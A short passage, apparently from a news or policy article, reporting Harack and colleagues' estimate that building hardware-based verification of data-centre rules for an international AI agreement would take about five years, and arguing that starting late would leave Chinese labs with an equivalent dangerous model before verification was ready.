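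Harack and colleagues think existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, but that developing a system to check rules for data centres more generally would take about five years of serious work. If Washington started that work only after an American laboratory had built a model dangerous enough to justify a deal, then even with a two-year American lead, Chinese laboratories could have an equivalent model three years before the system was ready.
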